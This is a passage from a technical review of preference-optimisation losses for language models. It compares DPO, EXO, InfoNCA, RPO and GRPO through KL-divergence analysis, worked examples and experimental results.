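A rejected response can be hard to distinguish from the preferred one merely because the two are nearly identical. In another test, each candidate set included a copy of the preferred response with two tokens swapped. DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 1.1% when it was trained with these copies as the rejected responses. DPO reached 23.6% when the rejected response was chosen at random from all the candidates, and MC-PO reached 29.0%.

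The statistical argument for MC-PO is weaker than these results. If the preferred response is a draw from π* and the rejected one is a draw from some distribution ν, the pairwise loss has its optimum where exp(s) is proportional to π*/ν. With many candidates from μ, MC-PO makes ν approximately proportional to μ·exp(s). Substituting this gives

exp(2s) ∝ π*/μ,

so differences between scores are only half as large as with random draws from μ. The scores count twice, once in choosing the response and again in the loss. Dividing by the selection probability would correct this, as Li and colleagues attempt to do for images.

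The Nectar experiments always used the top-ranked response as the preferred one, so the labels were hard and the loss had no finite optimum for a small number of responses to bias. The gains more plausibly come from larger gradients on informative pairs than from a better estimate of the normalising constant.

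## Which KL divergence does each loss minimise?

A loss on candidate sets can have the same optimum as a divergence over all responses without being the same objective. This matters most when the model cannot represent the tilted target, because minimising the two may then give different policies. Ji and colleagues base much of their case for EXO on the direction of its KL divergence. They argue that EXO is mode-seeking, meaning that it concentrates on the responses the target favours most, whereas DPO spreads probability across the target's modes and the poor responses between them. The argument is hard to check because papers use "reverse KL" for several quantities and disagree about which direction is the reverse one.

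### Three divergences, one name

Ji and colleagues use the term reverse KL for three divergences, all of which put the policy first. The penalty in the reward objective, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. KL(π_θ ‖ π*) measures how far the policy is from the optimum, which is the tilted target. Both of these cover all responses, while the EXO loss, KL(p_θ ‖ p_r), compares two softmaxes over K responses.

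The three KL divergences can differ widely. Before training, the KL penalty is zero and the other two are positive. The KL on the candidate set can later fall to zero while the policy is still far from the target on other text.

Changing the penalty also does something that changing the distance does not: it moves the target. Suppose the penalty were the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). The optimum would then be

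β·π_ref(y|x) / (λ − r(x,y)),

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. With four equally likely responses, rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and β = 1, this gives 0.64, 0.18, 0.10 and 0.07. The usual tilted target is 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, so the worst response would be more than twice as likely as before.

The f-DPO method changes the penalty in this way. f-PO keeps the usual penalty, and therefore the tilted target, but changes the divergence used to match the policy to that target. DPO belongs to both families, so Kim and colleagues are correct to describe it as both the reverse-KL case of f-DPO and the forward-KL case of f-PO.

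### What the losses become as K grows

To compare DPO with EXO, Ji and colleagues first generalise DPO to K responses with soft labels. The result is the same loss as InfoNCA, −Σ_i p_r(i)·log p_θ(i). Their Theorem 3.3 states that as K tends to infinity, for any parameters θ, the gradient of this loss equals the gradient of

KL(π*_r ‖ π̃_θ),

the forward KL over all responses. Here π*_r and π̃_θ are the same target and blend of policies as in the theorem for EXO.

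The proof uses the same large-K substitutions as EXO's, after which the average loss is

log K − KL(π*_r ‖ π_ref) + KL(π*_r ‖ π̃_θ).

Only the last term depends on the policy. The loss grows without limit as K increases, because picking one response out of more candidates is harder, but its gradient converges.

The table applies the same reasoning to the other losses. RPO, the framework of Sun and colleagues, allows either a KL divergence or a squared distance between the scores.

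| Loss | Minimised on the candidate set | Limit as K grows |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA | KL(p_r ‖ p_θ) | KL(π*_r ‖ π̃_θ), forward |
| DPO | KL(hard label ‖ p_θ) | None, because K is always 2 |
| EXO with rewards | KL(p_θ ‖ p_r) | KL(π̃_θ ‖ π*_r), reverse |
| EXO on preference pairs | KL(p_θ ‖ smoothed label) | None, because K is always 2 |
| Listwise DPO, random rankings | Sum of KL(p_r ‖ p_θ) over the sets that remain at each stage | A weighted average of forward KLs, per response |
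| RPO with its "backward" KL | KL(p_r ‖ p_θ) | Same as InfoNCA |
| RPO with squared distance | Half the squared distance between centred scores | Half the variance of s − r/β_r under π_ref, per response |

The entry for listwise DPO follows from treating a random Plackett–Luce ranking as the finishing order of a race. Each response finishes at a random time, exponentially distributed with rate w(y) = π*_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), so it is still running at time t with probability exp(−w(y)·t). With many responses, each stage of the ranking therefore compares π*_r with π̃_θ after multiplying both by exp(−w(y)·t) and renormalising. This is the forward KL of Theorem 3.3 only at t = 0. Later stages give less and less weight to the best responses, so most of the loss concerns how the policy orders the mediocre and bad ones. This many-response limit does not apply to rankings sorted by score.

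RPO's squared distance is not a KL divergence, but it is closely related to both the forward and reverse KL. Let d be the difference between a response's score and its scaled reward. When d is small, the forward and reverse KL on the candidate set are both about half the variance of d, with the responses weighted by p_r, so the direction of the KL hardly matters. The squared distance has the same form but weights the responses equally.

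### Forward, reverse and backward

The names in the papers conflict, although the formulas do not.

| Paper | Name for KL(target ‖ policy), as in DPO | Name for KL(policy ‖ target), as in EXO |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Forward | Reverse |
| Kim and colleagues | Forward | Reverse |
| Han and colleagues | Reverse | Forward |
| Sun and colleagues | Backward | Not used |

The f-PO paper puts the policy first in its f-divergences but keeps the standard names of the generators, so −log u, the generator of the reverse KL, gives the KL divergence with the target first. Han and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their argument order is unconventional and that their interpretations therefore differ from those of other papers. Their statement that DPO minimises the reverse KL appears to contradict Theorem 3.3 only because of this difference in labelling.

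RPO's distance takes the policy's scores as its first argument, a, and the rewards as its second, b. Sun and colleagues define the backward KL as KL(p_b ‖ p_a), which puts the rewards first. This is the same loss as InfoNCA's, where it is labelled "forward". Sun and colleagues' gradient, the policy's softmax minus the rewards' softmax, confirms this. DPO's loss is the case of this loss where the gap between the two rewards is infinite.

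### A target with two good answers

Theorem 3.3 and its counterpart for EXO cover the case of infinitely many responses. A small example with invented numbers shows that the contrast between the two KL directions can disappear when K is small.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, numbered −1, 0 and 1, that are equally likely under the reference policy. Responses −1 and 1 are good and response 0 is poor, and the tilted target gives the three probabilities of 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495 in that order. The policy has a single parameter θ, with π_θ(j) proportional to exp(θ·j). It can favour response −1 or response 1 but not both at once, so the target is not realizable. We take β_π = 1.

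| Loss | Best θ | Policy at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL over all responses | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Reverse KL over all responses | 3.45 or −3.45 | 0.001, 0.031, 0.968, or its mirror image |
| Forward KL on pairs | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
| Reverse KL on pairs | 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |

Over all responses, the example behaves as Ji and colleagues describe. Minimising the forward KL requires covering both good answers, which is only possible here by giving the poor one a third of the probability. Minimising the reverse KL puts 97% of the probability on one good answer and very little on the other. The reverse KL of that policy is 0.68 nats, compared with 0.91 for the uniform policy. With the reverse KL, users would see far fewer poor answers but also much less variety.

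On pairs, the uniform policy also minimises the reverse KL. The loss on the pair (−1, 1) is lowest when the two scores are equal. The loss on (−1, 0) is lowest at a negative θ, and the loss on (0, 1) at a positive θ of the same size. These last two losses sum to a constant minus twice the entropy of σ(θ), so their sum is lowest at θ = 0, where the entropy is highest.

The reason is the weight that EXO leaves out at finite K. At θ = 3.45, the policy gives responses −1 and 0 a combined probability of only 3%, so an error in their relative probabilities adds little to the KL divergence over all responses. But on the pair (−1, 0), the softmax rescales the two probabilities to sum to one, which puts 97% on the poor answer and gives a loss of 3.7 nats. The missing weight would multiply this loss by about 0.05. Mode-seeking arises when the policy can reduce the loss from a bad comparison by making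 both responses unlikely, and without the weight it cannot do this.

Larger candidate sets restore the effect gradually. For K independent draws from the reference policy, the curvature of the average reverse KL at θ = 0 has the same sign as

3 − log(49.5)·(1 − 2/K),

where 49.5 is the ratio of the target's probabilities for a good answer and the poor one. A positive value means that the uniform policy is at least a local minimum. The expression is positive up to K = 8 and negative from K = 9, where the best policy has to favour one end. At K = 4, which Ji and colleagues used in their main comparisons, the uniform policy is still the best one overall. The threshold depends on the target and on the model, so nine has no general significance. But a loss can have a mode-seeking limit without being mode-seeking at the K that people use.

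### A family of losses for pairs

With a single pair, there are no modes to choose between. Let m = s_w − s_l be the margin, the score of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and let p = σ(m). For smoothed labels of 1 − ε and ε, the loss of Han and colleagues is

(1 − ε)·f(p/(1 − ε)) + ε·f((1 − p)/ε).

Its slope with respect to the margin is

p·(1 − p)·[f′(p/(1 − ε)) − f′((1 − p)/ε)].

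For every f in the table below, the slope is zero when p = 1 − ε, which means a margin of 6.9 at ε = 0.001. The policy-implied softmax over a pair has only one free number, so it can match the label exactly, and all these divergences have their minimum at the same point. They differ in how steep the slope is on the way to that point.

| Divergence | f(u) | Slope at m = −6 | Slope at m = 0 | Slope at m = 3 |
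|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(policy ‖ target), EXO | u·log u | −0.03 | −1.73 | −0.18 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.1 | (u^0.9 − 0.9u − 0.1)/(−0.09) | −0.03 | −1.34 | −0.15 |
| Jensen–Shannon | u·log u − (u + 1)·log((u + 1)/2) | −0.01 | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√u − 1)² | −0.05 | −0.34 | −0.04 |
| Jeffrey | (u − 1)·log u | −1.03 | −2.23 | −0.22 |
| KL(target ‖ policy), smoothed DPO | −log u | −1.00 | −0.50 | −0.05 |

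The α-divergence moves from EXO's loss to smoothed DPO's as α goes from 0 to 1, and Jeffrey's divergence is the sum of the two. The DPO loss without smoothing has almost the same slopes as the last row, but never reaches zero.

At the start of training, every margin is zero and EXO's slope is about 3.5 times DPO's. Ji and colleagues trained both with the same learning rate and the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. A constant factor between the two slopes therefore has little effect on step size. The slopes are close to proportional for margins between 0 and 3, where EXO's is 3.5 to 4.4 times as large.

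DPO and EXO differ on pairs that the policy gets badly wrong. At a margin of −6, DPO's gradient with respect to the margin is twice as large as at zero, while EXO's is about 2% as large as at zero. In a batch that also contains ordinary pairs, DPO therefore gives the most weight to the worst errors, and EXO gives them almost none. EXO's weighting could help if many of those pairs are mislabelled, and it could hurt if the labels are right.

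Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this point for the family of losses they derive from Bregman divergences, another way of measuring the error in an estimated ratio. Within that family, the choice of loss changes the size of the gradient on each pair but never its direction. By the chain rule, the same holds for any loss that depends on the policy only through the margin, except that a loss with a finite target, such as EXO's, reverses the gradient once the margin passes that target. The combined gradient over many pairs can still point in a different direction, because each loss weights the pairs differently.

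### When the votes disagree

Hard labels create another difference between the two directions. Suppose that a share q of raters prefers response A to response B, and that training uses each vote as a separate label. DPO's best margin is the logarithm of the vote odds, log(q/(1 − q)). Pairwise EXO's average loss is lowest at a margin of

(2q − 1)·log((1 − ε)/ε).

DPO's forward KL averages the labels, while EXO's reverse KL averages their logarithms. With ε = 0.001 and a 73% majority, the margin is 1.0 for DPO and 3.2 for EXO, so EXO turns a 73% preference into a policy-implied probability of 96%.

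These margins can also contradict each other. For example, if three responses have scaled rewards of 2, 1 and 0, then under the Bradley–Terry model 73% of raters prefer each response to the next one down, and 88% prefer the best to the worst. EXO's formula gives margins of 3.2 between neighbours, which add up to 6.4 from best to worst, but it gives 5.3 when applied to that pair directly. No policy can satisfy all three margins, even with unlimited capacity and any number of votes. DPO's margins are 1, 1 and 2, which are consistent and lead to the tilted target.

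Kim and colleagues therefore classify pairwise f-PO, but not DPO, as a method that loses the original optimum. The hard labels cause this problem, not the reverse KL itself. If the label were q, both directions of the KL would have their minimum at q. A milder form of the same averaging probably occurs in ordinary datasets too, because the model pools single votes across similar prompts.

### What a lead on pairs can mean

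When Ji and colleagues trained EXO and DPO on preference pairs, EXO won by wide margins, and they attribute its lead to mode-seeking. As further evidence, they plotted estimated densities for prompts from film reviews. For each prompt, they drew 256 responses from the reference policy and compared the trained policies' probabilities with those of the tilted target. EXO's policy followed the target closely where the reference probability was high, while DPO's gave too much probability to responses that were unlikely under the reference policy.

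The plots show a difference between the two trained policies, but both were trained on pairs. Neither theorem about large K applies to pairs, and in the three-response example both KL directions lead to the same policy when the loss uses pairs. EXO gives little weight to badly misordered pairs, targets a finite margin and sharpens majority votes. Each of these could have contributed to the difference, and none requires the loss to approximate a reverse KL over all responses.

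When Kim and colleagues ran the pairwise EXO loss in their dialogue set-up, its win rates were within a point of DPO's, but its answers were less varied. The reduced variety is consistent with mode-seeking, but also with a loss that turns modest majorities into near-certainty. Han and colleagues did not find one best direction either, since their preferred α was near EXO's end in one set of experiments and near DPO's end in another. A cleaner test would hold the labels and pair weights fixed while increasing K, and check whether the gap between the two directions grew.

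Theory offers a further reason to separate the direction of the divergence from the source of the responses. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) assumes a realizable target language model π* for which the odds that a person prefers response a to response b are (π*(a|x)/π*(b|x))^γ. One of its methods trains on stored pairs with a forward KL, using labels from a reward model. Another minimises the reverse KL over all responses by reinforcement learning. With n preference pairs, both bring the forward KL to the target down at a rate of 1/n. Up to constants, the bounds are

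C_Π·log(|Π|/δ)/(γ²·n) for the forward KL on pairs, and

log(|Π|/δ)/n + C_R·log(|R|/δ)/(γ²·n) for the reverse KL over all responses.

Here |Π| and |R| are the numbers of candidate policies and reward models, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and each C grows when the stored responses cover the target's responses poorly. The second bound can be much smaller if reward models are easier to learn than policies. *Beyond RLHF* attributes this advantage to the fact that, in the reverse-KL method, only the reward model depends on the stored responses, while the policy learns from responses it generates itself. This explanation does not rely on mode-seeking, though we cannot tell from upper bounds which method does better in practice.

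## What do experiments on fixed datasets show?

Improvements over DPO could come from more responses per prompt, graded labels instead of a single winner, or a reverse KL instead of a forward one. Most studies changed at least two of these at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. In the best-controlled comparison, from 2025, Sun and colleagues tuned each loss separately and found that DPO did about as well as softmax matching with graded labels, and that two responses did about as well as four. Two studies from 2024 reported larger gains, but differences in settings and data could explain part of those gains.

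| Study | Model trained | Source of the responses | K | Temperatures | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3, 8B and 70B | The starting model | 2 and 4 | Tuned for each loss | The reward model that labelled the data |
| Ji and colleagues | GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B, ChatGLM2 6B | Existing preference pairs, or the starting model | 2, 4 and 8 | The same for EXO and DPO | Reward models, GPT-4 and, for one task, people |
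| Chen and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 17 other models | 2 to 4 | β_π = β_r = 0.01 by default | Mainly GPT-4 |
| Liu and colleagues | T5-large, 770M | The starting model | 8, and other list sizes | β_π = 0.05 | Three methods, including a reward model |
| Han and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct, among others | Preference pairs | 2 | Fixed, smoothed labels | AlpacaEval 2 and other benchmarks |

### A comparison with each loss tuned

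Because human judges are expensive, Sun and colleagues used a reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, to score both the training responses and the trained models' answers to new prompts. The experiment therefore measures how well each loss optimises a given reward, not whether the reward is right. The training data covered 120,000 prompts from people's conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, the team sampled several responses from the starting model and paired the highest-scoring one with another chosen at random.

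Their framework, RPO, compares two lists of K numbers using a distance D:

D[ β_π·ℓ_1, …, β_π·ℓ_K ‖ r_1/β_r, …, r_K/β_r ],

where ℓ_i is the log-ratio of response i. If D is the forward KL between the softmaxes of the two lists, the result is InfoNCA's loss. The squared distance subtracts from each number the average of the other K − 1 and then takes half the sum of the squared differences. In the earlier four-response example, the scaled rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1 become 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2, and the loss before training is 4.4.

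The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the trained model's answer scored higher than the starting model's. SimPO is the pairwise loss without a reference policy, and KTO labels each response individually as good or bad.

| Loss | K | 8B, chatbot prompts | 8B, AlpacaEval prompts | 70B, chatbot prompts | 70B, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 70.5 | 71.6 | 81.7 | 82.2 |
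| SimPO | 2 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 79.6 | 77.0 |
| KTO | 2 | 65.8 | 62.8 | 68.9 | 68.2 |
| Forward KL | 2 | 69.1 | 72.8 | 78.7 | 80.9 |
| Forward KL | 4 | 70.2 | 72.3 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Squared distance | 2 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Squared distance | 4 | 60.1 | 63.8 | 76.1 | 73.4 |

With K = 2, DPO and the forward KL use the same pairs and differ only in their labels, so this comparison isolates the effect of graded labels. On the 8B model, the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap for both sets of prompts. On the 70B model, DPO leads by 3.0 and 1.3 points, but each of these figures comes from a single training run. Even without variation between runs, a 3-point gap on 1,024 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

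The tuning covered values of 1/β_r from 1 to 100. If two rewards differ by 0.3, the better response's label is 0.57 when 1/β_r is 1 and practically 1 when it is 100. Tuning could therefore have made the labels nearly hard, so the comparison shows only that the option of using graded labels brought no clear benefit.

Raising K from 2 to 4 also made little difference. For the forward KL on the 8B model, the average reward on chatbot prompts rose from 5.496 to 5.525. This gain may be real, since the confidence intervals do not overlap, but it is only about a seventh of the gain from training at K = 2, which started from 5.284. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average fell from 5.623 to 5.618.

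The squared distance did clearly worse than the forward KL. One likely reason is that its gradient has no upper limit, so prompts with widely spread rewards can dominate training. The forward KL's coefficients are bounded, as explained in the section on EXO.

Sun and colleagues did not test the KL direction that EXO uses. An appendix lists a second KL version, but its printed formula is the same as the first version's.

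### More responses, or a better winner?

Before RPO, Chen and colleagues reported gains from a larger K. They trained on UltraFeedback and evaluated on MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades answers on a ten-point scale. At the same temperatures, InfoNCA and NCA scored higher with K = 4 than with K = 2, and they reached a given score with less divergence from the reference policy. But the best scores across all the temperatures tested were about the same for K = 2 and K = 4. This fits the later result because Sun and colleagues compared losses at their best settings.

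In both studies, the pair at K = 2 already contained the best of several responses, so a larger K added only rejected responses. In tests by Chen, Liu and colleagues on the Nectar dataset, using three random rejected responses instead of one likewise raised DPO's win rates by less than a point.

Liu and colleagues found that pairwise DPO, listwise DPO and LiPO-λ all improved when the list grew beyond two responses, and that LiPO-λ kept improving as the list got longer. If a list of two is just two random samples, the best response in a longer list will also be better on average. With normally distributed rewards, the best of two samples is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of eight is 1.42 above it. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having a better top response, which a pair could also include if one first sampled eight responses and kept the best.

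The same distinction may explain why two studies of DPO on all pairs in a list got different results. Liu and colleagues found that using every pair could beat sampling a single pair each time. Chen and colleagues found that using all six pairs made little difference compared with using a single pair that always included the top-rated answer.

| Training on UltraFeedback | MT-bench | AlpacaEval | Wins against one-pair DPO |
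|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.45 | 85.2% | not reported |
| DPO, one pair per prompt | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50.0% |
| DPO, three pairs | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO, all six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA, four responses | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA, four responses | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

InfoNCA has the highest score on both benchmarks, but NCA and three-pair DPO won more of their direct comparisons with one-pair DPO than InfoNCA did. The one-pair DPO model in the table is Zephyr-7B-β, which another team released. Chen and colleagues' own version scored 7.38 on MT-bench, which reduces InfoNCA's lead from 0.29 to 0.25.

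These leads are small compared with the noise in the benchmarks. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so InfoNCA's lead of 1.75 points over DPO has a standard error of about 1.4. Sun and colleagues tracked MT-bench scores while training on two different sets of prompts. The scores fluctuated too much to distinguish the two sets, even though the reward model's scores rose clearly. The UltraFeedback results may also be biased, because GPT-4 both rated the training data and judged the answers.

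InfoNCA's higher scores did not come from moving further from the reference policy. Its KL divergence from that policy was 0.47, compared with 0.53 for DPO and 0.39 for NCA. However, in the search over settings, some InfoNCA runs produced repetitive text and scored very badly, while no NCA runs did.

### How graded were the labels?

InfoNCA is meant to use the size of each reward, but its default β_r of 0.01 makes the labels nearly hard, as the section on InfoNCA showed. Chen and colleagues' published pseudocode does not rescale the ratings before computing the labels, and they state in an early version of the paper that they treat 0.01 as infinitely small. InfoNCA's lead over one-pair DPO must therefore come mostly from the extra rejected responses, or from chance.

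They also varied β_r from 0.01 to 3.33. At β_r = 1, a response rated one point higher than another gets a label e times as large, compared with e^100 times at β_r = 0.01, so the labels are graded. MT-bench scores changed much less with β_r than with β_π. One explanation they give is that GPT-4's ratings are too noisy for the differences between them to be useful. Another possibility is that training ends long before the policy reaches its target. Going from the lowest β_r to the highest raises the effective temperature 333-fold, which should change the result a great deal if the policy came close to the tilted target.

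Labels can also be too flat. For the loss they describe as equivalent to InfoNCA, Liu and colleagues labelled each of eight responses with its average probability of beating the responses in the list, itself included, then divided by the sum of the labels. If the ranking model is certain about every comparison and gives each response even odds against itself, the eight labels fall from 7.5/8 to 0.5/8 in steps of 1/8 and sum to 4. The best response then gets a target of 0.23 and the second-best gets 0.20, compared with 0.125 for a uniform target. At InfoNCA's default settings, the best response would get almost 1. Results for this loss are therefore weak evidence about InfoNCA as Chen and colleagues ran it.

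Including the reference policy in the scores mattered far more than the sharpness of the labels. When Chen and colleagues removed it by replacing the log-ratio with β_π·log π_θ, InfoNCA's MT-bench score fell from 7.63 to 4.65 and its KL divergence rose from 0.47 to 4.39. In theory, the optimum of this altered loss is proportional to exp(r/(β_π·β_r)) over all possible text, with nothing to favour fluent writing. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term raised the score to 7.15.

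### EXO's lead over DPO

Ji and colleagues report the largest differences between losses. The table shows how often each method beat the starting model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies in a dialogue. The rows with K = 4 use responses sampled from the starting model and scored by a reward model. Best-of-128 samples 128 answers and returns the one with the highest reward, without further training.

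| Method | Summaries, reward model | Summaries, GPT-4 | Dialogue, reward model | Dialogue, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 68.3% | 57.0% | 66.3% | 58.0% |
| EXO, pairs | 92.5% | 83.0% | 76.4% | 73.0% |
| Forward KL, K = 4 | 82.7% | 70.0% | 79.9% | 75.5% |
| EXO, K = 4 | 97.3% | 88.5% | 85.6% | 83.5% |
| PPO | 93.2% | 77.0% | 75.0% | 66.5% |
| Best-of-128 | 99.3% | 83.5% | 94.6% | 86.0% |

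The two rows with K = 4 are the best evidence for the reverse KL, because they use the same rewards, temperatures and source of responses. GPT-4 judged answers to only 100 prompts per task, comparing each pair in both orders. On summaries, EXO's lead of 18.5 points is still more than three standard errors. On dialogue, its lead of 8 points is about 1.4 standard errors and could be due to chance.

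The rows for pairs are harder to interpret because both losses used β_π = 0.5, which does not keep them equally close to the reference policy. If 73% of raters prefer one response to another, and training pools their votes, the best gap in scores is 1.0 for DPO and 3.2 for EXO, as the previous section showed. Dividing by 0.5 gives log-ratio gaps of 2.0 and 6.4, so DPO would multiply the odds between the two responses by about 7, and EXO by about 600. DPO would need a β_π of about 0.16 to produce the same change as EXO.

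Ji and colleagues justified their temperatures with tests on EXO and then used the same values for DPO, but they tuned PPO separately, with 15 trials on film reviews and 10 in total across the human preference datasets. The value of 0.5 is also far above the range of 0.001 to 0.01 that Sun and colleagues searched for the forward KL. DPO might have done better with a lower β_π, but these runs don't show how much of the gap that would have closed. Kim and colleagues later found that pairwise EXO and DPO scored within a point of each other on a dialogue task.

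One experiment does control for distance from the reference policy. Ji and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier's log-odds as the reward, and plotted reward against KL divergence at successive points in training. At the same divergence, EXO earned more reward than DPO when both were trained on pairs, and more than the forward KL objective when both were trained on scored responses. On this task, then, moving further from the reference policy does not fully explain EXO's lead.

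On a third task, following general instructions, EXO led its closest competitor by 10 points according to GPT-4 and by 5 points according to human judges. Three people judged each answer, but each comparison covered only 100 instructions, so the 5-point lead is weak evidence.

The results from Han and colleagues provide little evidence about which direction of the KL works better. They used an α-divergence, which lies between the two directions, and reached a win rate of up to 45.3% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 8B Instruct, after correcting for answer length. But on single pairs, the choice of divergence only changes how strongly each pair counts, as the previous section explained, so better results from one α need not come from mode-seeking.

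### Why the forward loss led in one study and lagged in another

In both studies from 2024, the forward KL on four scored responses did better than DPO on pairs. It gave the highest benchmark scores in the InfoNCA experiments and lagged well behind EXO in the other study. These results do not conflict, because Chen and colleagues did not test EXO in the InfoNCA experiments.

That improvement was 14.4 points on summaries, according to the reward model, and 1.75 points on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues kept the responses and ratings the same and changed only how many of them the loss used. When Ji and colleagues moved from pairs to K = 4, they also replaced human choices with a reward model's scores and replaced responses from several models with samples from the starting model. They then used the same reward model as one of the judges. Any of these changes could have contributed to the larger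 gain.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between the forward KL and EXO at K = 4 to mode-seeking. A simpler explanation is the reward temperature of 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means 73% of people prefer the better response. Dividing by 0.1 turns that difference into 10, so the better response gets a label about 22,000 times as large as the other's. With the forward KL, the policy is then trained on a nearly hard label for a modest preference, while EXO's early gradient still reflects the spacing of the rewards, as the section on EXO showed. So reversing the KL also changed how much information about the rewards reached the policy.

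One weakness of this explanation is that the squared distance also preserves the spacing of the rewards, yet it did worse than the forward KL in Sun and colleagues' experiments. A short calculation shows that the first step of the squared distance on a candidate set even points in the same direction as EXO's. However, the squared distance and EXO diverge later in training, when EXO gives less weight to responses with low softmax probability, and the two studies used very different settings. Running EXO and the forward KL at several values of β_r, with each loss tuned, would show whether the gap between them shrinks as the labels become softer.

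The film-review task raises the same issue at a larger K. The forward KL improved on DPO at K = 4 but got worse at K = 8, while EXO's curves began to converge as K grew. Ji and colleagues again attribute this to mode-seeking, and the three-response example in the previous section partly supports them, since the two directions differed there only when K was large enough. But β_r was 0.1 here too. A review that the classifier rates as 88% likely to be positive has log-odds one unit higher than a review rated at 73%, and dividing by β_r again turns this difference into 10. With a nearly hard label, the forward KL starts by pushing one response up and all the others down. At K = 8 it pushes down seven responses, several of which may be good, compared with three at K = 4.

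The decline at K = 8 also doesn't contradict the gains that Chen and colleagues saw, because they tested no higher than K = 4. Their responses came from 17 different models, so the rejected answers probably varied more in quality than eight samples from one small model. Lowering the probability of a rejected answer does little harm if it is clearly worse than the winner, but can also lower the winner's probability if the two are nearly equal.

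### New rounds of data

Sun and colleagues obtained a much larger improvement by repeating the procedure. After each round of training with the forward KL, they made the improved 70B model the new reference policy, sampled new responses from it and scored them. The win rate over the original model on chatbot prompts rose from 75.9% after one round to 85.2% after two and 90.3% after three. On AlpacaEval prompts, it rose from 79.3% to 88.1% and then 92.2%. DPO on the 8B model improved similarly, from 68.0% to 76.1% and then 83.0% on chatbot prompts, so the benefit does not depend on graded labels.

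Repeating training with newly sampled responses changes the target as well as the data. If every round fits perfectly at effective temperature β, the policy after n rounds is proportional to π_ref·exp(n·r/β), which is the tilted target at temperature β/n. Three rounds therefore have the same target as one round with a third of the penalty. The first round had already used tuned temperatures, so a weaker penalty alone probably does not explain the gain. Later rounds also included new prompts, and the new responses provide direct information about text that the original model rarely wrote and the improved model writes often.

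## How does the method work when the model trains on its own fresh samples?

In the experiments on fixed datasets, new rounds of data helped more than any change of loss. Online reinforcement learning takes this further by generating new responses from the current policy for every batch and discarding them after an update or two. The rewards usually come from automatic checks, such as whether a final number is right or a program passes its tests. Target Policy Optimization (TPO), from April 2026, and Listwise Policy Optimization (LPO), from May, apply softmax matching in this setting. The LPO analysis also shows that the standard algorithm already takes a first step of softmax matching without computing a softmax.

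### What GRPO does

That standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples K responses to a prompt from a snapshot of the policy, π_old, and turns each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

A_k = (r_k − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the K rewards. The first update then follows the direction

(1/K)·Σ_k A_k·∇log π_θ(y_k|x),

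which makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. If all K responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing.

Once the policy has moved away from the snapshot, GRPO multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It clips this ratio, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2, to limit how far one batch can move the policy. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so log π_θ(y_k|x) in the formula is a mean per token instead of the usual sum.

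### GRPO's first step is a reverse-KL step

Qu and colleagues compare this update with a softmax match on the same group. Let p_θ be the softmax of the log-ratios ℓ_k = log(π_θ(y_k|x)/π_old(y_k|x)), with β_π = 1. The target is softmax(A), which equals the reward-implied softmax p_r with a reward temperature of σ because μ cancels.

The proof starts from the coefficient of the reverse KL on the candidate set, which the section on EXO gave as

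p_θ(k)·[log(p_θ(k)/p_r(k)) − KL(p_θ ‖ p_r)].

The logarithm equals ℓ_k − A_k plus a constant that is the same for every response. The KL term is the average of that logarithm under p_θ, so the constant cancels. Writing d_k = ℓ_k − A_k, the coefficient becomes

p_θ(k)·(d_k − Σ_j p_θ(j)·d_j).

At the moment of sampling, π_θ equals π_old, so every ℓ_k is zero and p_θ is uniform. The average of d is minus the average advantage, which is zero, so the coefficient is −A_k/K. A gradient descent step on the reverse KL therefore raises each log-probability in proportion to A_k/K, just as GRPO does.

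Dr.GRPO and MaxRL differ from GRPO only in the temperature of this target. Dr.GRPO does not divide by σ, so its temperature is 1, and MaxRL divides by the mean reward, so its temperature is μ.

The equality holds only at one point, and the gradient there does not determine a unique target. For example, the same GRPO step is also a forward-KL step towards the distribution (1 + A_k)/K, provided no advantage is below −1. De Vries and colleagues derive GRPO differently, as a bound on the probability that a rater would pick a given response from the group. Softmax(A) is therefore one reasonable interpretation of GRPO's target. An algorithm definitely targets softmax(A) only if it keeps moving towards it after the first step, as LPO does.

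### Two correct answers out of eight

If two answers in a group of eight are correct, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer then has a weight of exp(1/0.433), or about 10.07, and each wrong answer has a weight of 1. The target puts 20.14/26.14, or 77%, of the probability on the two correct answers, which is 38.5% each.

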